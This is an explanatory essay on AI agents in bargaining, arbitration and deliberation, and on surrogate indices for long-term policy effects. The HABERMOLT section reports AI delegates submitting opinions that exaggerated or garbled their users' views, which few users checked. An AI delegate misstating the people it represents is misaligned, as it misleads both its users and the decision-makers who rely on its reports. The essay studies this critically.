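Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good, needed another, and could take one action per round. Two agents can swap, but in a larger group, the agent that has the good you need probably doesn't need yours. With twelve agents and randomly assigned goals, the chance that it does is one in eleven.

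Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs helped little, and the IOUs never came to be used as money, although the agents said in conversation that money would be a good idea. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, the success rate rose to 100 per cent.

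They conclude that agents need someone to design institutions for them. The experiment supports this for the agents they tested, whose models they describe only as state of the art. It is weaker evidence against planning, because an ordinary computer program with a list of what everyone had and wanted could have matched them all immediately. The exchange's task was also easy, and its prices never changed in the run with eight agents, so its success shows little about whether agents can discover prices.

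Other experiments also suggest that market design matters. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for consumers came close to the best possible outcome when they could go straight to the three best-matching businesses, but longer lists of search results made consumers worse off.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over 600 products in every pairing, 15,000 negotiations in all. When a mutually beneficial price existed, the models reached a deal 86 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its role. This is much higher than the 56 per cent in the party example, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the buyers' limits were often far above the sellers' and the models didn't necessarily exploit every advantage.

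The models differed much more in how they divided the gains. OpenAI's o3 kept 62 per cent of the gain when it bought from DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 12 per cent when it bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions, and it got the best prices and the most deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly and got the worst prices and the fewest deals.

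Some models also made deals they should have refused. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where sellers knew more than buyers, some agents kept trading when they would have done better to stay out. A person can guard against such mistakes by approving each deal, but their involvement may also make deals worse. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers and coaches with delegates in a bargaining game for several people. It reports an advantage for delegates and examines whether people with an adviser or coach made the AI's proposals worse by changing them.

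### Unequal delegates and collusion

The gaps between models would matter less if people could tell when their delegate was doing badly. Krier expects competition to solve this problem, because users would quickly identify and abandon poor agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded the employees' belongings without asking for approval. In the run where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

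In two other runs, Anthropic secretly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each run, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, so people with a weaker model couldn't easily make up for it with better instructions.

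This was a small trial among colleagues, and most of the goods were cheap, but the same percentage gap would be serious in a negotiation over wages or compensation for pollution. Krier suggests "agent vouchers", which would pay for everyone to have a basic delegate, as the state pays for public defenders, and expects the cost to fall towards zero. But equal bargaining power would also require the delegates to be about equally good. Forethought expects unequal delegates by default, since negotiation can use a lot of computing power and wealthy parties can buy more of it.

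When bargaining takes little time or effort, people can also form groups more easily. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose AI delegates agree within moments on the price they will charge a factory for its pollution, which would give the residents far more power than they have separately. But 10,000 landlords could use the same method to agree on a rent. A regulator would have to distinguish a union from a cartel, which would be harder if the negotiations were confidential. Forethought describes a similar dilemma with tools that introduce people with shared interests. Criminals can use the tools to find one another if those interests are kept secret, but governments and companies can use them for surveillance if they reveal too much.

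Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare. If sending an application takes no effort, for example, every job-seeker's agent may apply for every job, and employers will have to spend more on sorting the applications. The paper treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

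### Keeping people to their deals

Suppose the truck's agent agrees to pay for entering the street, but the company then denies the truck was ever there. Krier suggests holding the money in escrow, releasing it automatically, and tracking each party's reputation. Courts would still have to deal with companies that refused to pay.

In Forethought's proposal for AI arbitration, an AI system parses the contract before anyone signs and has both parties confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, the system collects messages and transaction records, interviews each side and lets them submit further evidence. It then considers the case from the viewpoint of each party, legal precedent and ordinary morality, simulates a debate if these viewpoints conflict, and explains its ruling. It can add a small penalty for evidence that is very likely fraudulent.

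According to Forethought, language models can already do basic versions of this, but may lack the judgement for important cases. They also can't resolve conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as whether the truck entered the street, and nobody can yet verify an arbitrator's neutrality to the standard the full proposal requires. Courts would have to recognise the rulings, or the contracts would have to be self-enforcing. Many agreements would also need a way to monitor compliance without exposing confidential data. Forethought suggests starting with minor disputes, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one whose decision counts.

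None of this helps much when one party controls the courts. Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, points out that people with political power can't make binding promises, because no outside body can enforce them. Suppose a ruling family has a monopoly that earns it £10 million a year and costs everyone else £50 million. The public could pay the family £20 million a year to open the market, and both sides would gain. But if the family keeps its power, it can take the money and later restore the monopoly, and if it gives up its power, the public can stop paying. Both sides foresee this, so the monopoly survives even if negotiating takes no time or money.

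The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports this argument. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more than others. AI could provide new ways to commit, but an automatic contract controls only what the parties have handed over to it, such as money in escrow. Krier acknowledges the problem and proposes public records of deals and automated audits, which would give a government more to lose by breaking its word. A government that can switch off the auditor has less to fear, though a public record might still help its opponents organise. Enforcement is also a problem in the mackerel dispute, because no outside body can readily force the governments to keep to a quota.

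Krier also excludes some dangers from bargaining. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen is not looking for a deal, so the state has to prohibit such acts and enforce the ban.

### Rights, wealth and people not yet born

Before delegates can bargain, a society has to decide who starts with which rights. Residents with a right to clean air can charge a truck's owner for using their street, but if the owner has a right to use it, they have to pay the owner to stay away. In Coase's example the starting rights don't affect the size of the herd, but here they can affect how clean the air is, because people can offer only what they can afford. Residents of a rich street might pay £50 a day to keep diesel trucks out while those on a poor street could pay only £5, even if the fumes did equal harm to the children on both. Giving residents the right would help both streets, but those on the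 poor street might still sell it cheaply because they needed the cash. People also tend to demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, and Krier leaves open whether delegates should correct for this.

People who haven't been born yet can't brief a delegate, but markets protect some of their interests indirectly. If the developer's building will make the neighbourhood unpleasant for fifty years, later buyers will pay less for the houses, and today's owners will include that loss in the minimum payment they would accept. This protection fails when buyers don't foresee the harm or when it falls on something nobody owns, such as the climate. A society could appoint a trustee to bargain for future people and give the trustee some rights that it could sell or withhold, but living people would have to choose the trustee.

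Long-term policies also need rules that last. A worker can't plan forty years of saving around a pension that delegates renegotiate every week. Krier agrees that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy the incentive to invest. Krier's proposal would let people lock in some rules by mutual agreement, while parking and noise rules stayed flexible.

Krier would start from the rights that existing law provides and leave changes to them to democratic politics, where each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. Delegates might help citizens deliberate about those changes, but they would then be helping to make a collective decision that also binds people who voted against it.

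## Can AI turn many people's views into one decision?

A decision that binds everyone needs a procedure for turning many opinions into one result. AI systems can read more opinions than any committee could, but reading faster does not remove every obstacle to combining them.

Suppose three voters must choose how to keep the state pension affordable. They can raise the pension age, raise taxes or end the triple lock.

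| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asha** | Raise the age | Raise taxes | End the lock |
| **Ben** | Raise taxes | End the lock | Raise the age |
| **Carla** | End the lock | Raise the age | Raise taxes |

Asha and Carla prefer raising the age to raising taxes. Asha and Ben prefer raising taxes to ending the lock. Ben and Carla prefer ending the lock to raising the age. Whichever option they adopt, two of the three prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, and it happens even though each voter's ranking is consistent. If they vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

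A cleverer voting rule can't fully solve this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who published the first version of the proof in 1950, studied rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, with ties allowed. Arrow's theorem states that for any finite number of voters greater than one, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent group ranking from every possible combination of individual rankings. If the group ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it must rank X at least as high as Z.
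- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two options.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference.

Groups can still make good decisions. The theorem means only that every rule must give up at least one condition, and sometimes giving one up does little harm. The first condition, for example, covers every possible combination of rankings, but many combinations cause no trouble. If the three voters were only choosing a pension age, and each preferred ages closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal would beat every other age in a majority vote. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so voters could instead score each option out of ten and add up the scores, but then somebody has to decide that Asha's seven means the same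 as Ben's.

More computing power doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the rule has everyone's complete ranking. But AI might change the options or how people rank them. It could suggest a fourth pension plan that all three voters prefer, or explain each voter's reasons to the others so that some change their minds.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to do this is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. A round takes about 15 minutes:

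1. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
5. People rank these statements themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
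6. The machine writes revised statements in response. People rank those too, and finally choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method in effect ignores the narrowest of these majorities, so A wins. But if the language model had not written B, C would have beaten A. The Schulze method does not meet Arrow's third condition, so adding or removing a statement can change which of the others wins. It does prevent near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote, though.

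Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to write statements. The writer earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs and had no critique round, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still endorsed them more after an adjustment for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view.

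The discussions also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so mediation seems to have had an effect beyond exposure to other views. This effect may not have required AI, however, because views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

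Minority opinions had more than proportional weight in the statements written after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numbers and estimated how far each statement leaned towards each side. The average minority made up 29 per cent of its group, and its weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 after the critiques. But people's views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

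Most participants came from an online research platform, but 200 formed a representative sample of the UK population and met as a virtual citizens' assembly for three one-hour sessions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 per cent for making asylum easier to obtain. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, so these shifts show that people responded to one another, not that they became better informed.

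### From five people to thousands

The assembly met in 2023, and the machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Later models can take in thousands of opinions at once, but that doesn't guarantee a good summary. In a follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that seeking approval from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was faithful.

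One proposal is to split 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. An AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal's proponents have not yet tested it, and the seating could affect the result. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and four of them favour a new road. If two supporters sit at the first table and two at the second, the road has a majority at two of the three tables, although five of the nine people oppose it. Including minority views in the statements would reduce this effect, but someone would still have to assign the seats.

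Ordinary language models that summarise many opinions have a worse record of representing minority views than the Habermas Machine. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the result. The researchers scored the summaries with another model trained on 3,600 human evaluations. That model matched human judgements only moderately well, but the finding still suggests that the Habermas Machine's results won't automatically carry over to large summaries by ordinary models. DeepMind had trained the Habermas Machine for its task, and dissenters in small groups could object to a draft before it became final.

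Even an accurate account of a minority's view may not help the minority. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system rephrased the junior's private messages and posted them without saying whose they were. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that juniors whose messages were relayed this way participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. They were happier when the AI system made counterarguments of its own.

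### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can also produce several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the people. The statements may contradict one another.

Their standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The list fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other possible statement 5 or higher, and each of them rates their assigned statement below 5. The same test applies with every other rating in place of 5. For *n* people and *k* statements, the group must include at least *n*/*k* people.

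To meet the standard, an AI system first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some missing statement 5 or higher. In the first round in which any of them received a statement, all 20 were still available, so the system could have chosen the missing one. It would have chosen a different statement only if at least 20 people rated that one 5 or higher too. Everyone who received the chosen statement therefore rates it at least 5, so the 20 people can't all have statements they rate below 5.

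The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because only one of the 20 has to be well represented. It also assumes that the AI system predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved that a version of the guarantee weakens gradually as the system makes mistakes. For example, if its only mistake is to find statements with half as many supporters as the best ones, the guarantee still protects groups twice as large.

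The sequel also lets the length of each statement vary. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority view gets nine-tenths of the space, because giving each view a single sentence would be misleading.

Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. They then matched the statements to a new sample of 100 people for the best overall fit, and 84 of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the same survey answers, the figure was 78. The original method therefore did only modestly better, at least on an issue where the main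 positions are already familiar.

A list like this avoids Arrow's problem because making it doesn't require choosing between the statements. It can show a legislature what people think about abortion, but the legislature still has to write a law.

### Delegates that deliberate

All these methods take up people's time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates handle most of each user's participation. A delegate chats with its user and keeps a file on the user's values. It regularly checks the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements, and can add one of its own. The Schulze method then selects a winner. If someone adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates reconsider.

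Users can also have their delegate interview them about a topic before it writes an opinion, which seems to make the opinions less alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that delegates wrote on their own had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 after a topic interview. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Delegates that users ran on outside systems wrote opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747, and those with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive ones.

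This is probably because a delegate without specific instructions says what its language model would have said anyway. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people interviewed may have been unusual. Varied opinions also don't necessarily match what users think. Asking users whether they agreed with what their delegates had written would be a better test.

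Users can correct their delegates at any time, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. But of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their delegates submitted, but many may never have checked it.

In the few detailed corrections, several users softened claims that were too strong, and one changed a description of AI from "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Another user couldn't understand the opinion written in their name. The site may have encouraged the exaggeration, since it instructs delegates to take a clear position and avoid hedging. A correction usually updates the delegate's file, which affects what it writes later, but the mistake remains in earlier debates, so users with more active delegates have more to fix.

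Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, and found a trade-off between how well a statement represented the delegates and how usable it was for a policymaker. The website's own method was the most representative. The most usable statements came from a single prompt that asked a language model to be specific and encouraged it to name who should do what by when. Almost everyone can accept that "AI systems should be transparent", but some of them will object to a requirement for annual audits.

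Two AI judges disagreed about the size of the trade-off. They compared each method's statements with a basic AI summary and recorded how often the method's statement represented a delegate's user better. The most usable method did so 26 per cent of the time according to one judge and 87 per cent according to the other. Both judges scored the website's method higher, at 62 and 93 per cent respectively, so the direction of the trade-off is more certain than its size. Human users might disagree with both judges.

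### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares its users to people isolated in pods. Sætra argues that deliberation builds trust and empathy partly through friction between people, and that a machine that optimises wording for agreement may not address their conflict. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether people came to respect their opponents more. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of steering deliberation.

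In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A group could endorse a statement that its members agree on one point and disagree on another, and then vote on the second. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt pressure to change their own. They concede that face-to-face meetings may build more trust, but point out that these exclude nearly everyone a policy will affect.

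This reply shows that an AI mediator can be useful without producing consensus. It is less convincing as a defence of measuring success by approval, because people may approve of a statement that hides an awkward disagreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. Zaghouani proposes that every draft name an unresolved conflict, and that people be able to challenge each clause and trace it to the opinions behind it. Nobody has yet shown that this works better, but it would make false agreement easier to spot.

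People may also approve of a statement because they think a machine is neutral. In a letter summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that trust in the Habermas Machine may rest on a misunderstanding of its design choices, such as how it combines rankings. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), however, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If those people stay away, even a perfect summary of the participants' views will misrepresent the public.

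### From a statement to a decision

Asha, Ben and Carla could all endorse a statement that the state pension should be affordable and fair to every generation. But it would barely help the government choose a policy, because each of them could cite it to support a different one. A more useful statement would name a pension age and a date, but then some workers would have to wait longer for their money, and at least one of the three would probably withdraw their support.

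At that point the group needs a vote, and the majority cycle returns unless somebody has changed their mind or found a better option. Someone also has to choose the voting rule and the list of options. Tessler and colleagues intend the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject, which keeps it a broker. If a government made the winning statement binding, the machine would become a decider, and its choice of candidate statements could determine who lost. People would also have more reason to exaggerate, and the Habermas Machine relies on sincere opinions. Nobody knows how well it would work if a strongly worded critique could save someone a year's pension.

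Whether the losers would accept the result depends on more than its wording, because some of their disagreement may be about facts. Asha may favour a higher pension age because she thinks most people in their late sixties can find work, while Ben opposes it because he thinks they can't. A mediator can include both beliefs in a statement, but that can't settle which one is true.

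## How can a policy's effects be estimated before decades have passed?

Research could in principle settle Asha and Ben's disagreement about jobs for people in their late sixties, but many effects of long-horizon policies take decades to appear. The most direct way to measure them is to run a randomised trial and track everyone in it, which is slow and harder than it sounds.

### A trial after thirteen years

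In 2000 Honduras began paying rural families if their young children had regular health checks and their older children went to school. The payments averaged 4 per cent of household income, and the schooling payments stopped once a child had completed fourth grade. The trial covered 70 municipalities with some of the country's highest rates of malnutrition. A random draw gave 20 of them the payments alone and left 20 as a comparison group. The other 30 received investment in schools and clinics, and most of these also received the payments. The programme ended in 2005. The comparison group never joined it, although in most trials of this kind the comparison group eventually does.

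*Experimental Long-Term Effects of Early-Childhood and School-Age Exposure* (Molina Millán, Macours and colleagues, 2019) used the 2013 census to look for lasting effects of the basic payments. Non-indigenous women aged 19 to 23 had completed about half a grade more schooling than those in the comparison group. They were also about 1 percentage point more likely to have reached university, an increase of roughly half. Indigenous men gained little schooling. Among non-indigenous men in their mid to late twenties, the share who had emigrated rose from about 3 to 7 per cent.

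After two years, primary school enrolment had risen by about 3 percentage points. An official who saw that figure in 2002 would have had no particular reason to expect more university students a decade later, let alone more emigrants.

By 2013, about 40 per cent of women and over 30 per cent of men in the oldest group of non-indigenous adults lived outside the municipality where they were born. The programme had also made some young men less likely to move within Honduras, so comparing the current residents of each municipality would have mixed its effect on schooling with its effect on who stayed. Molina Millán and colleagues therefore grouped people by birthplace. This assigns people who moved before the programme began to the wrong municipality. They made up 1 to 17 per cent of people, depending on age, sex and ethnicity. Few of them had moved between the payment and comparison areas,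 so the errors probably make the effects look only slightly too small.

Emigrants were harder to account for because the census recorded which household members had gone abroad but not how much schooling they had. The study underestimates the programme's effect on men's schooling if the programme mainly led better-educated men to leave, and overestimates it if those who left were mainly less educated. The census may also have missed some young men altogether, although the gaps were no larger in one group of municipalities than in the other.

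The census didn't record earnings either. A separate labour survey showed no strong gains in earnings within Honduras for people aged 19 to 26, but many of them had only just started work. So after 13 years, nobody could yet say whether the programme had raised lifetime incomes, which was one of its main purposes. The government had begun a successor programme in parts of the same region in 2006, without waiting to find out.

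### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Medical researchers often can't wait for the final outcome, so they may judge a cancer treatment by whether tumours shrink instead of by how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several short-term outcomes into a prediction of a long-term one. Researchers can use this prediction, called a surrogate index, to estimate a policy's long-term effect early.

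Suppose a city tests a tutoring programme for ten-year-olds and wants to know how it will affect their earnings at 40. The researchers need two sets of data. The trial data record each child's background, whether the child had tutoring, and test scores a year later. The historical data record the same background facts, test scores at 11, and earnings at 40 for an older generation that had no tutoring.

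Let *Y* be earnings at 40, *S* the test scores, *X* the child's background, and *W* whether the child had tutoring (1 for yes, 0 for no). The method has three steps:

1. Use the historical data to estimate the average earnings of people with each combination of scores and background. This gives the index, *h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], where E means the average and the vertical bar means "given".
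2. Put each trial child's scores and background into *h* to predict the child's earnings.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the children without tutoring from the average for those with it.

If scores and earnings have a straight-line relationship, one multiplication gives the estimated effect on earnings. Suppose tutoring raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely scores vary). If each standard deviation is associated with an extra $3,000 a year in earnings at age 40, the estimated effect is 0.2 × $3,000 = $600 a year.

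The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the symbols below, ⟂ means "is statistically independent of".

- **Random assignment:** *W* ⟂ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X* in the trial. Here *Y*(1) and *S*(1) are a child's earnings and scores with tutoring, and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) are the same child's without it. A fair lottery for places is enough to ensure this.
- **Surrogacy:** *W* ⟂ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the trial. Among children with the same scores and background, knowing who had tutoring wouldn't help anyone predict their earnings. Tutoring must therefore affect earnings only through the scores.
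- **Comparability:** *P* ⟂ *Y* | *S*, *X*, where *P* is the set of data that a person comes from. People with the same scores and background must have the same earnings prospects in the trial as in the historical data.

To see why these are enough, start with the average earnings of the tutored children, which nobody has yet observed:

E[*Y* | *W* = 1] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 1] | *W* = 1 ]

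= E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] | *W* = 1 ], by surrogacy

= E[ *h*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1 ], by comparability

The first line relies only on the fact that an overall average is the average of the averages within each group. Surrogacy then removes the need to know who had tutoring, and comparability allows the historical relationship to be used in place of the future one. The same steps work for the children without tutoring. Because a lottery decided who got tutoring, the difference between the two averages is the effect of tutoring.

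The researchers can't check these assumptions with their data, because neither dataset records both who had tutoring and what they earned at 40.

### How a prediction goes wrong

Suppose tutoring also makes children more persistent, which no test measures, and this adds $200 a year to their earnings. The true effect is then $800, and the estimate of $600 misses a quarter of it. Adding a measure of persistence to *S* would correct the estimate. This is the main reason to combine many early outcomes, since one test score is unlikely to reflect everything a programme changes.

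The estimate can also be wrong even if tutoring affects earnings only through scores. Ambitious parents might raise both their children's scores and their later earnings. If nobody has recorded the parents' ambition, some of the $3,000 is due to the parents rather than the scores. If the score itself is worth only $2,000, tutoring adds $400 through the scores, and the index's estimate of $600 is too high by half. If tutoring also adds $200 through persistence, the two errors cancel and the estimate is correct by luck.

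Hidden causes like this can even make a harmful policy look good. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a product change increases short-term use but causes more users to leave in the long term.

A new policy may also improve an early sign without improving the long-term outcome that the sign usually predicts. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. People who click on an informative advert are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would help. Drilling pupils for a test can cause the same problem, because it raises their scores without teaching them much else.

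### Six quarters against nine years

The best way to test a surrogate index is to use it on an old trial whose long-term results are already known. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were eligible for the programme's services and a randomly chosen comparison group of 1,040 were not. Records of employment, earnings and welfare payments cover the next 36 quarters (nine years).

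Athey and colleagues tried to predict a programme's nine-year result in Riverside, California, from its early quarters. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built an index from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations, ignoring who had been in the programme there. Over the full nine years, the programme in Riverside raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

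| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Assuming after six quarters that the effect would continue at the same level would have overestimated it by more than 80 per cent, while the index was almost exactly right. Similarly, six quarters of data gave an estimate for earnings of $239 a quarter, close to the true figure of $249.

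According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which examines how companies assess their products, some practitioners use the simpler method of multiplying the short-run effect by a conversion factor. In Riverside the right factor after six quarters would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that without long-term results from similar programmes.

The test favoured the index in some ways. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already in the data. The early measures were also of the same kind as the final one, and the other three locations ran versions of the same programme. Predicting earnings at 40 from test scores at 11 would be much harder. In an earlier version of *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) left open whether childhood measures alone could predict the effects of childhood programmes on earnings.

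Since this trial had long-term results, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy held up well, but comparability did not. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and early record. This caused little error in the estimated effect, probably because a shortfall that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The error would have been larger if an early job had added less to long-term employment in Riverside than elsewhere, because the programme's effect came through early jobs.

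The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect on employment from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption, the range runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. In either case, the data alone couldn't show whether the programme had helped.

Researchers in 1990 would also have found it hard to know that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index gave 4.2 points, about a third too low. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched the long-term results of past trials. Researchers evaluating a new job programme could then look up which early measures to use and how long to wait.

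Such a library would be useful to governments. The lecture *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) begins with a request for help in predicting the effects of a New York City programme that helps people find work by building connections between them. But a contact might lead to a better job after five years without affecting the first six quarters of employment records, so an index that worked for GAIN might underestimate this programme's effects.

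### Nine more trials

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test on nine trials from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and the follow-ups lasted 5 to 20 years. For each trial, they hid the later outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the estimated effects with the real ones. They measured effects on income, schooling and depression in standard deviations to make them comparable.

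The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated effects by about 0.05 on average, which is about half the average true effect. Five ways of building the index, from a regression on a single early outcome to a machine-learning method called XGBoost, all had average errors between −0.049 and −0.059 when they used early outcomes alone. The index tended to underestimate larger effects by more. For example, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations was typically estimated at about 0.09, although random noise in the trials' results may exaggerate this pattern.

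The most likely cause is that the surveys didn't measure all the ways a policy affects later outcomes. If deworming raises income partly through schooling, which the surveys measured, and partly through social skills, which they didn't, the index includes only the gain from schooling. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, whose forecasts for individuals were too close to the average. This explanation is less convincing because even a perfect index varies less than real outcomes. It predicts the average outcome for people with the same early record, which leaves out the effects of later luck.

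The index's errors could be larger for a new policy than they were in these trials. Bernard and colleagues built each index from the trial's own comparison group, so the people in the historical data lived in the same places at the same time as the people in the trial. Such a close match would be rare in practice. Researchers also tend to run long follow-ups when the early effects were large, which may make later effects easier to predict.

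It is less clear which policies are hardest to predict. The error grew by a little under 0.01 standard deviations with each extra year between the early measures and the final outcome, but this could be due to chance. Errors were larger for programmes with several parts (0.107) than for simple ones (0.059), but the study compared only 16 programmes. The longest follow-up lasted 20 years, so the study can't show how an index would perform over 40.

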